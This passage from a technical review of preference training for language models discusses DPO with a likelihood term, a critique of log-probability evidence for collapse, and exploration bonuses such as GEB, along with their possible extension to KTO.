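Pang and colleagues' results also complicate the explanation. They fine-tuned a second starting model on the winning solutions, which raised accuracy to 65.2%. Ordinary DPO then lowered it to 60.3%, while DPO with the added term raised it to 73.1%. The term therefore still helped after some fine-tuning on the task, though their model may have been undertrained compared with one that had seen 510,000 solutions. They also used a higher learning rate, $7\times10^{-7}$, and allowed up to 5,000 steps per round, which gave DPO more opportunity to lower the probability of the winning solutions. The term may have helped mainly by counteracting that effect.

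*A Survey on Large Language Models for Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) gives a related reason why the starting model matters. Drawing on earlier theoretical work, it argues that DPO lowers the probability of losing responses faster than it raises that of winning ones, which makes the result sensitive to the quality of the initial fine-tuning. If the model already gives good solutions a high probability, it depends less on DPO to raise that probability.

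Other evidence from already capable models mostly goes against the term. It gave no benefit in the online maths runs on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct described earlier. In Yu and colleagues' image experiments, a similar term reduced performance on most tasks but helped where the model needed to unlearn a bad habit, such as stating a total before counting the objects.

### Whether the log-probabilities show collapse

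Xiong and colleagues blame the lower accuracy on collapse. At step 200 of the third round, the average log-probabilities were:

| Loss | Winners | Losers |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | −166 | −350 |
| DPO with the likelihood term | −126 | −222 |

They read the higher values as evidence that the term concentrates the policy's distribution further. There is some logic to this, because if the responses were fresh samples from the policy, their average log-probability would be minus the policy's entropy, and values closer to zero would mean less variety.

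But these are training responses written by earlier policies, and 200 steps of training have since raised the log-probability of some and lowered that of others. The added term is meant to raise the log-probability of winners, so one would expect −126 even if variety had not changed. The losers' higher value may only mean that the term also raises the log-probability of text that winners and losers share.

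Length could also explain the difference between −166 and −126, because a log-probability is a sum over tokens and the two runs had generated different data by the third round. If winners were 24% shorter in the run with the added term, that alone would account for the difference.

The numbers are therefore compatible with collapse but do not establish it. Sampling both policies again on the same prompts, then comparing the methods used in correct and incorrect answers separately, would settle the question. Pang and colleagues' results suggest indirectly that variety can survive with the term. Taking the most common answer among 32 samples raised their final model's accuracy from 81.6% to 88.7%, which is possible only if the samples still disagree. But the same vote had added 15.1 points before training, so the disagreement had shrunk or become less useful as accuracy rose.

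DIVE cannot separate the two effects either, because all its runs, including the ordinary ones, used equal coefficients for the likelihood term and the DPO loss.

### Bonuses for exploration

Another change to the loss tries to make the policy sample unfamiliar responses in the next round. Its basis is a principle from reinforcement learning called optimism in the face of uncertainty, which treats an option as promising until the data show otherwise. The common form adds a bonus $B$ when fitting the reward:

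$$\min_r\;\mathcal{L}_{\text{BT}}(r)-\kappa B(r),\qquad B(r)=\max_\pi\Big\{\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[r(x,y)\big]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})\Big\}$$

$\mathcal{L}_{\text{BT}}$ is the Bradley-Terry loss on the preference pairs, and $\kappa$ sets the strength of the bonus. The bonus is meant to favour rewards that fit the data but are otherwise as high as possible, so that the policy tries responses the data barely cover.

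*General Exploratory Bonus for Optimistic Exploration in RLHF* (Li, Oh and Li, 2025) proves that this form does not encourage exploration. In the DPO derivation, any reward equals the best policy's implicit reward plus a term $c(x)$ that is the same for every response to the prompt. Substituting this into the bonus leaves only $c(x)$, which cancels in the preference loss. Any increase from the bonus is the same for every response, so the bonus cannot change which policy is best.

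Replacing the KL divergence with some other measures of distance makes the problem worse, because the bonus is then largest when the policy equals the reference model. It therefore favours responses that the reference model already produces often.

The proof counts more against the general formula than against the earlier algorithms. If we fix $c(x)$ by requiring the average reward over some standard set of responses to be zero, the bonus becomes $-\beta$ times the average of $\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ over that set, and it does push the policy away from those responses. Li and colleagues acknowledge that the practical versions of earlier bonuses work through approximations and adaptations, and show that these versions fit within their own framework.

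Their General Exploratory Bonus (GEB) requires the push towards a response to be weaker the more often the reference model produces that response. One version for the KL divergence is

$$B=-\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{\text{ref}}}\big[\pi(y|x)\big]$$

Its derivative with respect to $\pi(y|x)$ is $-\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)$, so in the four-response example it would push A's probability down four times as hard as D's. The preference loss would then determine which responses gain the freed probability. Two other versions replace $-\pi$ with functions that also fall as $\pi$ rises. A maths solution can have a probability as low as $e^{-166}$, which would make this bonus negligible unless it is rescaled, for example by averaging over tokens.

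In practice, Li and colleagues compute the bonus only on rejected responses, to avoid lowering the probability of preferred ones. The bonus therefore pushes the probability of rejected responses down further. It can make an unsampled solution more likely only if that solution receives some of the freed probability.

They ran three rounds of chat training with two models. With the KL divergence, a reward model scored the DPO-trained Mistral above its starting version in 78.4% of comparisons, and the three GEB versions won between 79.7% and 81.0%. For Llama-3-8B, DPO won 73.1% and GEB between 74.3% and 75.0%. The best earlier bonus reached 79.7% on Mistral and 74.2% on Llama, so GEB's advantage over the methods they criticise is small.

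The variety of wording hardly changed. The share of distinct n-grams of one to four words rose by at most 1.6%, and one version slightly lowered it for two and three words. The GEB policies sampled more responses that were unlikely under the reference model. This shows that they moved away from the reference, but a policy can do that while giving much the same response every time.

The maths results are more impressive. Li and colleagues removed the prompts that Qwen2.5-7B could solve within two samples and trained the model on the remaining 12,000. The table gives pass@16 in per cent. OlympiadBench and AIME 2025 contain competition problems.

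| Loss | MATH500 | OlympiadBench | AIME 2025 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 89.8 | 57.8 | 23.2 | 56.9 |
| GEB based on $-\pi$ | 92.8 | 64.6 | 28.2 | 61.9 |
| GEB based on $1/\pi$ | 93.0 | 65.8 | 29.5 | 62.8 |
| GEB based on $\operatorname{arctanh}(1-\pi)$ | 92.8 | 64.6 | 29.4 | 62.3 |

All three versions beat DPO on every benchmark, with average gains of 4.9 to 5.8 points. AIME 2025 has only 30 problems, so its figures are uncertain. Without pass@1 scores, we cannot tell whether the bonus improved accuracy, variety or both. Either would help on hard prompts, where the main difficulty is finding a first correct answer.

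In the chat runs, the bonus worked when it was between one millionth and one hundredth of the main loss. Larger bonuses interfered with learning and smaller ones had no effect. A bonus can target the responses that the reference already favours, which gives it an advantage over the entropy reward that failed to keep entropy stable in the online maths runs. That reward flattens every choice. No experiment here compares the two directly.

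### Applying these changes to KTO

DIVE's selection would need the least adjustment for KTO, since developers could use the chosen correct and incorrect responses as separate examples. They could also keep varied correct responses from prompts that produced no incorrect ones. DivPO's rule would also work when the good and bad groups differ in quality, but its version for equally good responses would not, because developers would have to label a valid response "undesirable" just for being common.

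The likelihood term would still act at full strength on desirable responses where KTO's weight has shrunk. This would help raise the probability of correct solutions when it has fallen too far for KTO to recover, but it would also restore the influence of wrong labels.

The proof about exploration bonuses relies on a loss that compares two responses and does not change when the same amount is added to both. KTO measures each response against a baseline, so the proof does not directly apply to it. In KTO, the practical version of GEB, an extra push against rejected responses, would resemble raising $\lambda_U$, which developers can already do.
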